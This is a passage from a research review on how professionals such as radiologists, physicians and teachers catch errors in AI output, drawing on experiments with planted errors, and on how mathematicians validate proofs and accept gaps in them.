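The same research group had earlier tested wrong output more directly in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). They assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included cancers that the software had missed. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked only the wrong areas on 11 and nothing on nine. Twenty professionals read the cases with the software's output, and 19 others later read them without it.

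| Software's output on the cancer | Caught with the software | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, but with those excluded, readers still caught only 61% with the software, compared with 73% without it. Readers with the software also recalled fewer healthy cases, about 10% compared with 14%. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that they caught fewer cancers partly because they were more reluctant to recall anyone.

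Alberdi and colleagues had not planned the second group when they began, so they could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers who used the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who did not. This imbalance would, if anything, have favoured the software users, who did worse. The researchers did not report results separately by qualification, so the experiment can't show whether radiologists were less misled by the software than other readers.

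When AI software leaves a cancer unmarked, a reader may stop searching too early, or may notice something ambiguous and take the lack of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes eye-tracking evidence for the first explanation. When an AI system failed to flag a cancer, the median catch rate fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Knowing what a tumour looks like helps little if the reader doesn't look at the right part of the image.

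### Knowing the tool

All 20 readers who used the software in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues knew it from the earlier trial. It had correctly marked most of the cancers in that trial, but only a third in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. Their experience with the software had given them a reasonable expectation that was wrong for these cases, and they did not correct it during an hour or so of reading.

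In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, the five breast radiologists who had used computer-aided detection before caught 72.0% of cancers without the software and 70.7% with it. The two who had never used it caught 80% either way. Past use brought no obvious advantage, though seven radiologists are too few to conclude more than that. Formal training in AI is not a reliable safeguard either, since *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians with such training.

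Familiarity could also help if users learned from their own results that a tool was unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians do this. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. Recovery rates were in fact the same in both classes, so the classification was meaningless.

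In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others, when the right answer for both groups was 50. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the right answer was zero.

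The physicians may have kept believing the label because it affected which outcomes they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fare without the drug. In the second, the physicians left more of them untreated. Across both classes of patients, the average participant saw roughly 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. That was enough evidence to raise doubts, but a physician would have had to keep count of the recoveries to notice.

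Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, without presenting the labels as coming from an AI. Their study serves as a lay baseline, although comparing separate experiments can't show whether physicians did slightly better or worse. The physicians reported an average of more than ten years of professional experience, but the disease was fictitious, so none of that experience concerned it. Deferring to a classification system may also be sensible when nothing else is known about the patients. That defence is weaker for the final ratings, in which the physicians judged a drug whose results they had just seen.

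### Why the experiments disagree

The main evidence that expertise protects against wrong AI advice comes from the very experienced radiologists. They rejected correct suggestions about as often as the beginners did, but chose the right category far more often when the suggestion was wrong. Suspicion of the AI alone would not explain both results. The radiologists also had relevant knowledge and an image to apply it to. Neither the tutors nor the physicians had that advantage, so their experiments were weak tests of domain expertise. The reanalysis in which skilled readers got worse depends on six people and on cut-offs chosen after the fact.

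Results from practice also give some reason to doubt that the harm from AI errors generally outweighs the help professionals get from AI. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and left the share of healthy women correctly cleared unchanged. According to the review, the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies. However, such a trial measures only the net effect. Detection could rise even if AI led readers to miss many cancers they would have caught alone, as long as it helped them find more that they would have missed.

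However, even the best-placed experts in the simulated-AI experiment failed on most of the wrong suggestions. Professional mammogram readers caught about a fifth of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, less than half the share caught by colleagues who never saw its output. An organisation that relies on expert checking needs to know how many errors experts miss, not only that novices would miss more. On the present evidence, relevant expertise raises the catch rate for wrong advice but leaves a large share of errors undetected.

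Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether the AI's error is a wrong statement or an omission. A reader can compare a wrong BI-RADS category with the image and dispute it. When the software fails to mark a cancer, the reader has to find it without help, while the missing mark suggests that there is nothing to find. AI answers can contain both kinds of error. A specialist can recognise a false theorem in a proof, but has to think of an omitted case unprompted.

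The choice of score also matters, because overall accuracy can reward deference. In the tutoring experiment the AI was right 80% of the time, so people who deferred to it scored well. In the last 40 mammograms the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. If the reported rates apply to those images, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right overall and the very experienced about 71%, close to the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. The correct suggestions that the very experienced readers rejected almost cancelled out the errors they caught. People can lose more by rejecting correct suggestions when the AI is much better than they are. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

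Experts might do better if they reached a verdict before seeing the machine's. Vinas and colleagues mention this design as an alternative to their own, in which the label came first. Readers in the mammography experiments were told to examine the films normally before turning to the software's output, but they did not have to commit to a decision at that point and could still change their minds after seeing an image without marks. Recording the first verdict would also provide the unaided baseline that the simulated-AI experiment lacked, and would show which correct judgments each expert gave up after seeing the suggestion.

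## Experiments in which professionals check AI output with planted errors

A professional can accept a wrong answer because they don't know enough to see the error, or because they see it and let it stand. Comparisons between experts and novices mostly test the first possibility. In several recent experiments, only qualified people reviewed AI output with planted errors. These experiments can't show what expertise adds because they included no novices, but some can show how often professionals accept an error they could have corrected.

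### A wrong mark with the answers beside it

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece, averaging about 20 years of experience, each reviewed one student exercise in their own subject. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist that labelled each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Each answer was worth two points, so teachers could work out the right mark from the checklist. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the 5 too harsh (the fair mark was 8), while others saw only one, which made it too lenient (the fair mark was 2).

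Goulas and colleagues told roughly half of the teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from an AI grading system, and the rest that it came from a colleague. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off the fair mark.

| Supposed source of the 5/10 | Average error when the 5 was too harsh | Average error when the 5 was too lenient |
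|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.38 points | 1.93 points |
| AI system | 1.58 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, and by 0.20 points (about 14%) without adjustment. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41 points, doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues did find a significant difference between the two effects when they analysed all the teachers together.

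Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when it was labelled as an AI's, and missing knowledge can't explain the difference. Both groups saw the same exercise and checklist, and the labels were randomly assigned, so on average the groups were equally knowledgeable. Even someone who had never studied Ancient Greek could have counted the correct answers. The label gave no information about the student's work, so it changed teachers' willingness to overrule the mark.

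This looks like what signal detection theory calls a stricter criterion, meaning that teachers need more evidence before they object to an AI. The experiment can't confirm that, because every mark in it was wrong. Teachers who defer to an AI may also be less likely to wrongly change its correct marks, but only an experiment that includes correct marks could measure that benefit.

The label's effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists had an advantage, but the two results are compatible if experience helps mainly by teaching people what the right answer looks like, since the checklist gave every teacher that knowledge.

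The label also explains only a small part of the remaining error. Even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and teachers could see the answers, their final marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark. Some teachers may have disagreed about what was fair. In their comments, teachers wrote that marking should take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, and a teacher who refuses for such reasons to give a struggling student 2 out of 10 has not overlooked anything. Random assignment should make these views equally common under both labels, so they don't undermine the comparison, but they make the remaining error a poor measure of carelessness. The teachers also had little at stake. The survey took a median of about seven minutes, and the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

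### Which teachers deferred, and why

The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, were in the humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. It had no significant effect among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, were in science and mathematics or were less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues suggest these results challenge the belief that people who are good with technology are better at overseeing AI.

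The evidence that the effect differs between groups of teachers is weak, because an effect can be significant in one half of a sample and not in the other even if it differs little between them. For example, the estimate for all teachers who saw a harsh mark has a standard error of about 0.1 points. If those teachers were split in half by age, the standard error would be about 0.14 for each half and about 0.2 for the difference between them, so the halves would need to differ by roughly 0.4 points for the difference to be significant. The estimate for teachers under 51 was 0.46. If the average across all ages was 0.30, the estimate for the older half would be about 0.14, which is only 0.32 lower. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals for some subgroups overlap. They also compared teachers on many characteristics, which makes it more likely that a few differences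 appeared by chance.

Their explanation for the deference is also uncertain. After entering a mark, teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, fairness, responsibility and other qualities. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, which Goulas and colleagues interpret as teachers deferring to an AI they considered more competent. Yet the researchers also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. If so, higher perceived ability can't explain the extra deference to the AI. Teachers also gave these ratings after deciding on the mark, so those who had just let the 5 stand had a reason to rate the grader well.

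### Physicians trained to question a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians, like most graders, had to work without an answer key. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources, but did not have to.

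The recommendations were free of errors for half of the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three other physicians, who did not know each participant's group, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first choice was the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

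These averages understate the drop in accuracy on the flawed cases because they also include the three cases with correct recommendations. If the physicians in the second group did as well on those three as the first group, their first choice was correct in about 62% of the flawed cases, roughly 29 points lower than in the first group.

The 62% can't be read as the share of errors physicians caught, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. A physician who never opened a flawed recommendation could still reach the right diagnosis without catching an error. Every participant had received 20 hours of training, so the trial also can't measure what the training achieved. It shows only that flawed recommendations could still mislead trained physicians.

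The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician might do just as badly after a wrong suggestion from a colleague or a textbook. The trial can't rule this out, because it attributed all of its wrong suggestions to ChatGPT.

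Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no unaided group. If physicians without AI would also have diagnosed about 62% of the three altered cases correctly, the gap between the groups would be due only to the correct recommendations helping the first group.

The experiment with teachers did compare an AI with a human source, and its results mostly support the reply. Teachers who saw a harsh mark from a colleague were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. The AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points to that error when the mark was harsh and added no detectable error when it was lenient. People may therefore defer more to a machine than to a colleague, but the extra deference was small compared with the error teachers made after seeing a colleague's harsh mark. It is unclear how much of that error the colleague's mark caused, because Goulas and colleagues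 had no group of teachers who marked the exercise without seeing a suggestion. Physicians judging an uncertain diagnosis may also react to an AI label differently from teachers with a checklist.

An organisation needs to know which explanation is right to choose a remedy for missed errors. Hiding that an answer came from an AI can remove only the part of the problem that depends on the label. Asking graders to work out their own answer first could also reduce the influence of a wrong human suggestion.

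### Warning lights and explanations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

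The physicians with warnings scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher in diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, it would be about 15 points on those. Some of it could have come from the other three, if a favourable rating encouraged physicians to accept correct advice they would otherwise have doubted. Suspicion of every recommendation would probably have lowered scores on the cases with correct advice, so the warnings seem to have helped physicians tell flawed advice from correct advice rather than only making them more suspicious.

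However, the physicians may have discriminated better because they had a second opinion, not because they read the recommendations more carefully. Planted errors also make that second opinion look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When an AI system makes an error of its own, other systems sometimes share it, as Schmitt and colleagues found with research-level mathematics, so the light could be green for a wrong answer. The physicians in the warning group also saw both ChatGPT's general accuracy figure and the ratings for each case, so the trial can't show whether the general figure was useful on its own.

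An explanation might also help by giving a grader reasoning to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats among 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist wrote a diagnosis for 20 real cases with scans. A control group worked without AI, and the other three groups each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. The errors were GPT-4's own rather than planted, so they were realistic, but GPT-4's error rate differed between formats.

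| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Radiologists followed it when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% |

A radiologist "followed" GPT-4 if their diagnosis matched its first choice. The rates are ranges because they differed between cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

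Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with the control group, while the other two formats, a ranked list and a single diagnosis, brought no significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning outperformed the single diagnosis because GPT-4 was right slightly more often with it and radiologists were more likely to follow GPT-4 when it was right.

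Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases in which GPT-4's output was right in every format or wrong in every format, to remove differences in its accuracy between formats. Among these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This result doesn't show that format is irrelevant, because the restriction also removed the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference.

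The high rate of agreement with wrong first choices in the ranked list is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so physicians don't think of a sixth. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in that format, compared with four when it reasoned step by step. The wrong diagnosis may have been especially tempting in the additional cases, and some radiologists might have chosen it without help.

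In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong verdicts when they saw written reasons. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did not accept wrong answers clearly more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. Unlike the tutors, they may have known enough to find fault with bad reasoning. Specialists reading cases in their own subspecialty also benefited from step-by-step reasoning and were about 13 points more accurate than specialists without AI. That figure covers all cases, so it doesn't show whether specialists were better at rejecting GPT-4's errors.

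### Disagreeing with the AI without changing a rating

All of these experiments measured the professional's final answer, but none recorded whether a teacher who let a harsh mark stand had noticed that it was wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured experts' agreement with the AI separately from their final ratings. They asked 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated every video without AI. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, stated on a five-point scale how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating.

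Dong and colleagues told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were fake. The analysis covers 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. If a rating of one or two on the agreement scale counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, well above the d′ of about 0.4 that tutors and non-tutors reached with the AI's verdict alone in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Rating the videos beforehand may have helped the experts, but the two tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to that.

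The experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too critical, which is consistent with the teachers' deference to harsh AI marks.

The average of 44% may be too optimistic for plausible errors, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that an expert could not verify from the video. One video already contained an error of this kind. Its narration placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis, but DNA is copied before meiosis begins. The AI judge flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video without AI. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts' experience was in teaching, and catching this error required knowledge of cell biology.

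The reference scores are also less certain than an answer key. One researcher set them after seeing the AI's comments, and the experts' unaided ratings agreed only moderately with each other. Some apparent misses may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion. But detection hardly changed when Dong and colleagues took the reference scores from the experts' unaided ratings instead.

The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised faulty output without necessarily changing their ratings. But the experts had made their ratings before seeing the AI's score, so keeping a rating was often the right response, and an error in the score could do damage only if an expert moved towards it. The paper reports that 17% of the revised ratings on planted errors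 moved towards the wrong score and away from the reference, which would be about 11 of 312 ratings. The same reluctance meant that when the AI was right, some experts kept ratings that its advice could have improved.

The teachers in Greece started from someone else's mark, so accepting it left the error in place, whereas an expert in Taiwan who made no change kept the AI's error out. Reluctance to change a number can cause misses in one workflow and prevent them in another. Because of this reluctance, a catch rate that counts the errors graders notice can be much higher than one that counts the errors they correct. For example, if graders noticed 44 of 100 wrong answers but overruled the AI on only half of those, they would correct only 22.

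Dong and colleagues suggest treating an expert's disagreement as a signal for further review, so that an error the expert notices gets a second look even if the expert changes nothing. Suppose experts with the catch rate and false alarm rate in this study checked 1,000 AI scores, of which 100 were wrong. They would send 44 wrong scores and 90 correct ones to a second reader, and would let the other 56 wrong scores through.

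## How mathematicians check proofs and why they accept gaps

A mathematician checking a proof has an advantage over the physicians and teachers in these experiments, because a proof should contain everything needed to verify it. In practice, authors leave out many steps, and readers have to decide which omissions to question. Researchers in mathematics education use the term "proof validation" for reading a purported proof to decide whether it is correct, and they have mostly studied it with short proofs written by people.

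### Structure, steps and unstated reasons

A reader validating a proof has to check its overall structure, meaning whether the parts would prove the theorem if each were sound. Suppose the theorem is that whenever n² is divisible by 3, so is n. One attempted proof starts with an n² that is a multiple of 3 and immediately writes n as 3m. The algebra in the next line is correct, but writing n as 3m already assumes that n is divisible by 3.

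The reader also has to ask why each line follows from the earlier ones, and proofs often omit the reason. Another attempt at the same theorem moves from "n × n = 3x" to "3 divides n" without explanation. The step is valid because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The same step would be wrong with 4 in place of 3, since 6 × 6 is divisible by 4 but 6 is not.

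Both attempts appear in Inglis and Alcock's 2012 experiment, reported in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. They write that a reader at such a step has to notice that it needs a reason, work out which reason the author had in mind, and judge whether that reason holds.

In 2008, the mathematics education researcher Keith Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they validated proofs. According to Inglis and Alcock, some of them bridged gaps by trying examples or sketching an informal argument instead of deriving the missing step. Such checks can reassure a reader about a true step, but a false claim can also hold in most of the examples a reader tries.

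### A harmless gap and a fatal one

Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and there are infinitely many primes of each type. The table gives a short argument for each.

| Step | Primes with remainder 3 | Primes with remainder 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose there are only finitely many: p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. | Suppose there are only finitely many: p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. |
| 2 | Let a = 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1, which has remainder 3. | Let a = 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 1, which has remainder 1. |
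| 3 | Every number with remainder 3 has a prime factor with remainder 3. | Every number above 1 with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. |
| 4 | No prime on the list divides a, since each divides a + 1. | No prime on the list divides a, since each divides a − 1. |
| 5 | So a has a prime factor with remainder 3 that is missing from the list, a contradiction. | So a has a prime factor with remainder 1 that is missing from the list, a contradiction. |

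The author asserts step 3 without giving a reason, which leaves a gap in both arguments. For remainder 3, the gap is harmless. A number with remainder 3 is odd, so each of its prime factors has remainder 1 or 3. The product of numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1, since (4s + 1)(4t + 1) = 4(4st + s + t) + 1. If all the prime factors had remainder 1, the number would too, so at least one must have remainder 3.

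For remainder 1, step 3 is false, because two primes with remainder 3 can multiply to give a number with remainder 1, as in 3 × 3 = 9 and 3 × 7 = 21. The proof fails as a result. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 21, and neither 3 nor 7 is the new prime that the argument needs. The argument for remainder 3 works in a similar example. A list of 3, 7 and 11 gives a = 923 = 13 × 71, and 71 is a new prime with remainder 3.

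A reader who tests the false claim on 5, 13 and 17 will find that it holds. It holds for eight of the 12 numbers of this type from 5 to 49 and fails only for 9, 21, 33 and 49. Knowing that the theorem is true doesn't expose the error either. The author could fix the proof by letting a = (2p₁p₂…pₙ)² + 1, because every prime factor of such a number has remainder 1. Using that fact without giving a reason would also leave a gap, but a number theorist would accept it as a standard result.

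### What mathematicians and students caught

Inglis and Alcock used a version of the false argument about primes in their experiment, which compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Participants read six purported proofs on a screen that tracked their eye movements, took as long as they liked and judged each proof valid or invalid. The researchers presented four of the proofs as students' work and two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

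Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. The validity of the other three was debatable, so Inglis and Alcock did not score verdicts on them as right or wrong.

| Purported proof | Type | Mathematicians who rejected it | Undergraduates who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with n standing for two different numbers | Clear mistake | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, assuming the conclusion | Clear mistake | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
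| Infinitely many primes with remainder 1 | Clear mistake | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, by contradiction | Debatable | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, without saying why 3 divides n | Debatable | 7 of 12 | 14 of 18 |
| The integral of 1/x, as a limit | Debatable | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |

The mathematicians caught every clear mistake. The undergraduates rejected the clearly wrong proofs 48% of the time and the debatable ones 52% of the time, so they showed no sign of telling the two types apart.

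The mathematicians' perfect record comes from short, undergraduate-level proofs, most of them labelled as student work, which invited suspicion. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many errors they would catch in a research paper. We also can't calculate a false alarm rate from the experiment, because none of the six proofs was clearly valid.

Mathematicians gave different kinds of reasons for rejecting the debatable proofs. One complained that the proof by contradiction had most of the ingredients but not in the right order. Others objected that the calculus argument lacked a definition of the exponential function or relied on unstated assumptions, though one of these critics thought it was probably valid anyway. In 2008, Weber's eight mathematicians had read the same four divisibility proofs. All eight agreed on two of them, one dissented on another, and two dissented on the last.

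The undergraduates and mathematicians in the eye-tracking experiment did not differ significantly in total reading time, which averaged roughly two minutes per proof. But the undergraduates spent 55% of their time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at the formulae for about six minutes in all, so the difference came from the extra time mathematicians spent on the words, which contain most of the logic.

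The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and the extra movements were mainly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reasons that connected one line to the next. To test this, they counted how often people reading the proof about primes looked back one line and then returned. Mathematicians averaged 14.9 more of these look-backs at steps that needed a reason than at steps that did not, while undergraduates averaged 5.0 more. But the proof had six steps that needed a reason and only two that did not. If these counts are totals, part of the difference between the groups would appear even if mathematicians looked back more often at every step.

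### Do mathematicians skim a proof first?

Many mathematicians say they skim a proof for its structure before reading it closely. Several described doing this when Weber interviewed them in 2008. In a later survey by Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of respondents agreed that they commonly did so with proofs in respected journals.

The eye movements of the 12 mathematicians at Loughborough were evidence against this. On average, they first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she typically scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match her description.

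Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that averages hide differences between individual readings. In their analysis, half of the mathematicians had read the calculus argument through once within the first 30% of their time. They also objected that the proofs were too short to show how experts normally read.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming*, answered that an early glance at the last line is not evidence of skimming, because a blink or a head movement can cause one. One mathematician's gaze landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return there until 51% had passed. Across all readings of the calculus argument, the fastest first read-through took about 30% of the reading time, which they considered too long for a skim. They accepted that mathematicians might read longer proofs differently.

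Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, then asked ten mathematicians each to bring a research paper they had been planning to read. The papers ran from four to 53 pages, and the sessions lasted between 17 and 65 minutes. After smoothing out stray glances, the researchers counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. Nobody skimmed. Five people read more or less straight through, and three read through and then went back to particular sections. One of the other two got stuck near the beginning, and the other spent much of the session taking notes.

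The set-up may have discouraged skimming, because readers had to page through the paper in order with cursor keys. They were also reading to summarise the paper, not to find errors. That difference may not matter much, since Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between how people read for these two purposes. Mathematicians may also mean something much slower by "skim" than the researchers had in mind. Inglis and Alcock suggest that even an hour with a paper might count as skimming. Either way, mathematicians' descriptions of their reading are an uncertain guide to how they check proofs.

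### Agreement on standard proofs, disagreement on gaps

The mathematicians who split six to six over the calculus argument may have disagreed because some missed a flaw, or because they had different standards for what a proof must spell out. To investigate this, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). These mathematicians also disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

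The researchers then showed the participants who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most still accepted it. If they had overlooked the problem, more of them would probably have changed their minds, so the result suggests that mathematicians apply different standards. It isn't conclusive, because people can be reluctant to withdraw a judgment they have just given.

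Participants who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This could be because a reader who rejects a proof can usually point to a particular step, while a reader who accepts one can't be sure they haven't missed an error. But the more confident participants weren't necessarily right, because the mathematicians had no agreed standard for judging the argument.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement when they asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% agreed on three of them. The mathematicians accepted the typical proofs and unanimously rejected an argument based only on examples. They were divided over the other two, with 62% accepting a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepting a visual proof. Many knew that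 colleagues might disagree with them about these unusual cases.

These results are compatible because the two studies used different sorts of argument. Weber and Czocher varied the method of proof, and mathematicians largely agree about which methods are legitimate. Judging the calculus argument depended on how much an author may leave unsaid, and mathematicians have no common rule for that. High agreement on typical proofs also doesn't show how often the same readers would catch a false step in one.

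Even a celebrated proof can seem imprecise to many mathematicians. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians, including 47 doctoral students, to rate a proof from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of especially elegant proofs. The theorem says that if a finite set of points in the plane does not lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. At the crucial step, the proof relies on a diagram to show why one distance is smaller than another. When the researchers grouped participants by their ratings, the 51 in one group generally found the proof precise, while the 61 in the other two groups generally did not. Participants did not judge whether the proof was valid, so many who found it imprecise may still have accepted it.

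### Why readers accept gaps

Some gaps are routine because a specialist can fill them almost at once, like the gap in the argument about primes with remainder 3. Writing out every such step would make most proofs too long to follow. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) quotes a referee who asked for a paper to be shortened because it explained methods already available elsewhere.

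Authors also leave gaps on purpose. Greiffenhagen cites the philosopher Don Fallis for the point that omitting steps is an accepted part of communicating a proof. A teacher may leave out a reason so that students have to find it. Tolerance for gaps also depends on the proof's audience and purpose. Weber and Czocher noted that mathematicians tolerate gaps less in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one published for recreation.

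Other gaps survive because refereeing conventions do not require anyone to check every line. The philosopher Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about how they referee papers. According to Greiffenhagen's summary, they compare the results with what they already know and usually check in detail only what looks surprising or suspicious. In an earlier survey of 13 journal editors, only half expected referees to check all the details of a proof.

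Greiffenhagen's study draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals, and on 100 technical reports by referees. His interviewees said checking a paper took eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours on one. Because the work takes so long, most editors ask only one referee to do it.

Many interviewees said they looked for the places where the main difficulty had to be, instead of reading papers line by line. They often knew these places from having worked on the problem themselves. One said he would open a 70-page paper at page 37 for this reason. Referees also look closely when a result seems too strong for the methods, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent and believed the rest because it was plausible.

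Mathematicians can be wrong about how they read, as the skimming dispute suggests, so their accounts call for some caution. Their accounts are also better evidence about leading journals than about lesser ones, because Greiffenhagen's interviewees mostly discussed leading journals. The written reports are firmer evidence, and they show that referees check to very different standards. Some certified that everything was correct, while others admitted that they had not checked every detail.

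This selective approach makes sense if errors usually occur where the mathematics is difficult. It fails when the mistake is in a step that seemed to the author too easy to need an argument, because the referee is likely to pass over it for the same reason. The false claim about primes with remainder 1 is this kind of step. All 12 mathematicians in the eye-tracking experiment rejected the proof that contained it, but they had only nine lines to read rather than 34 pages.

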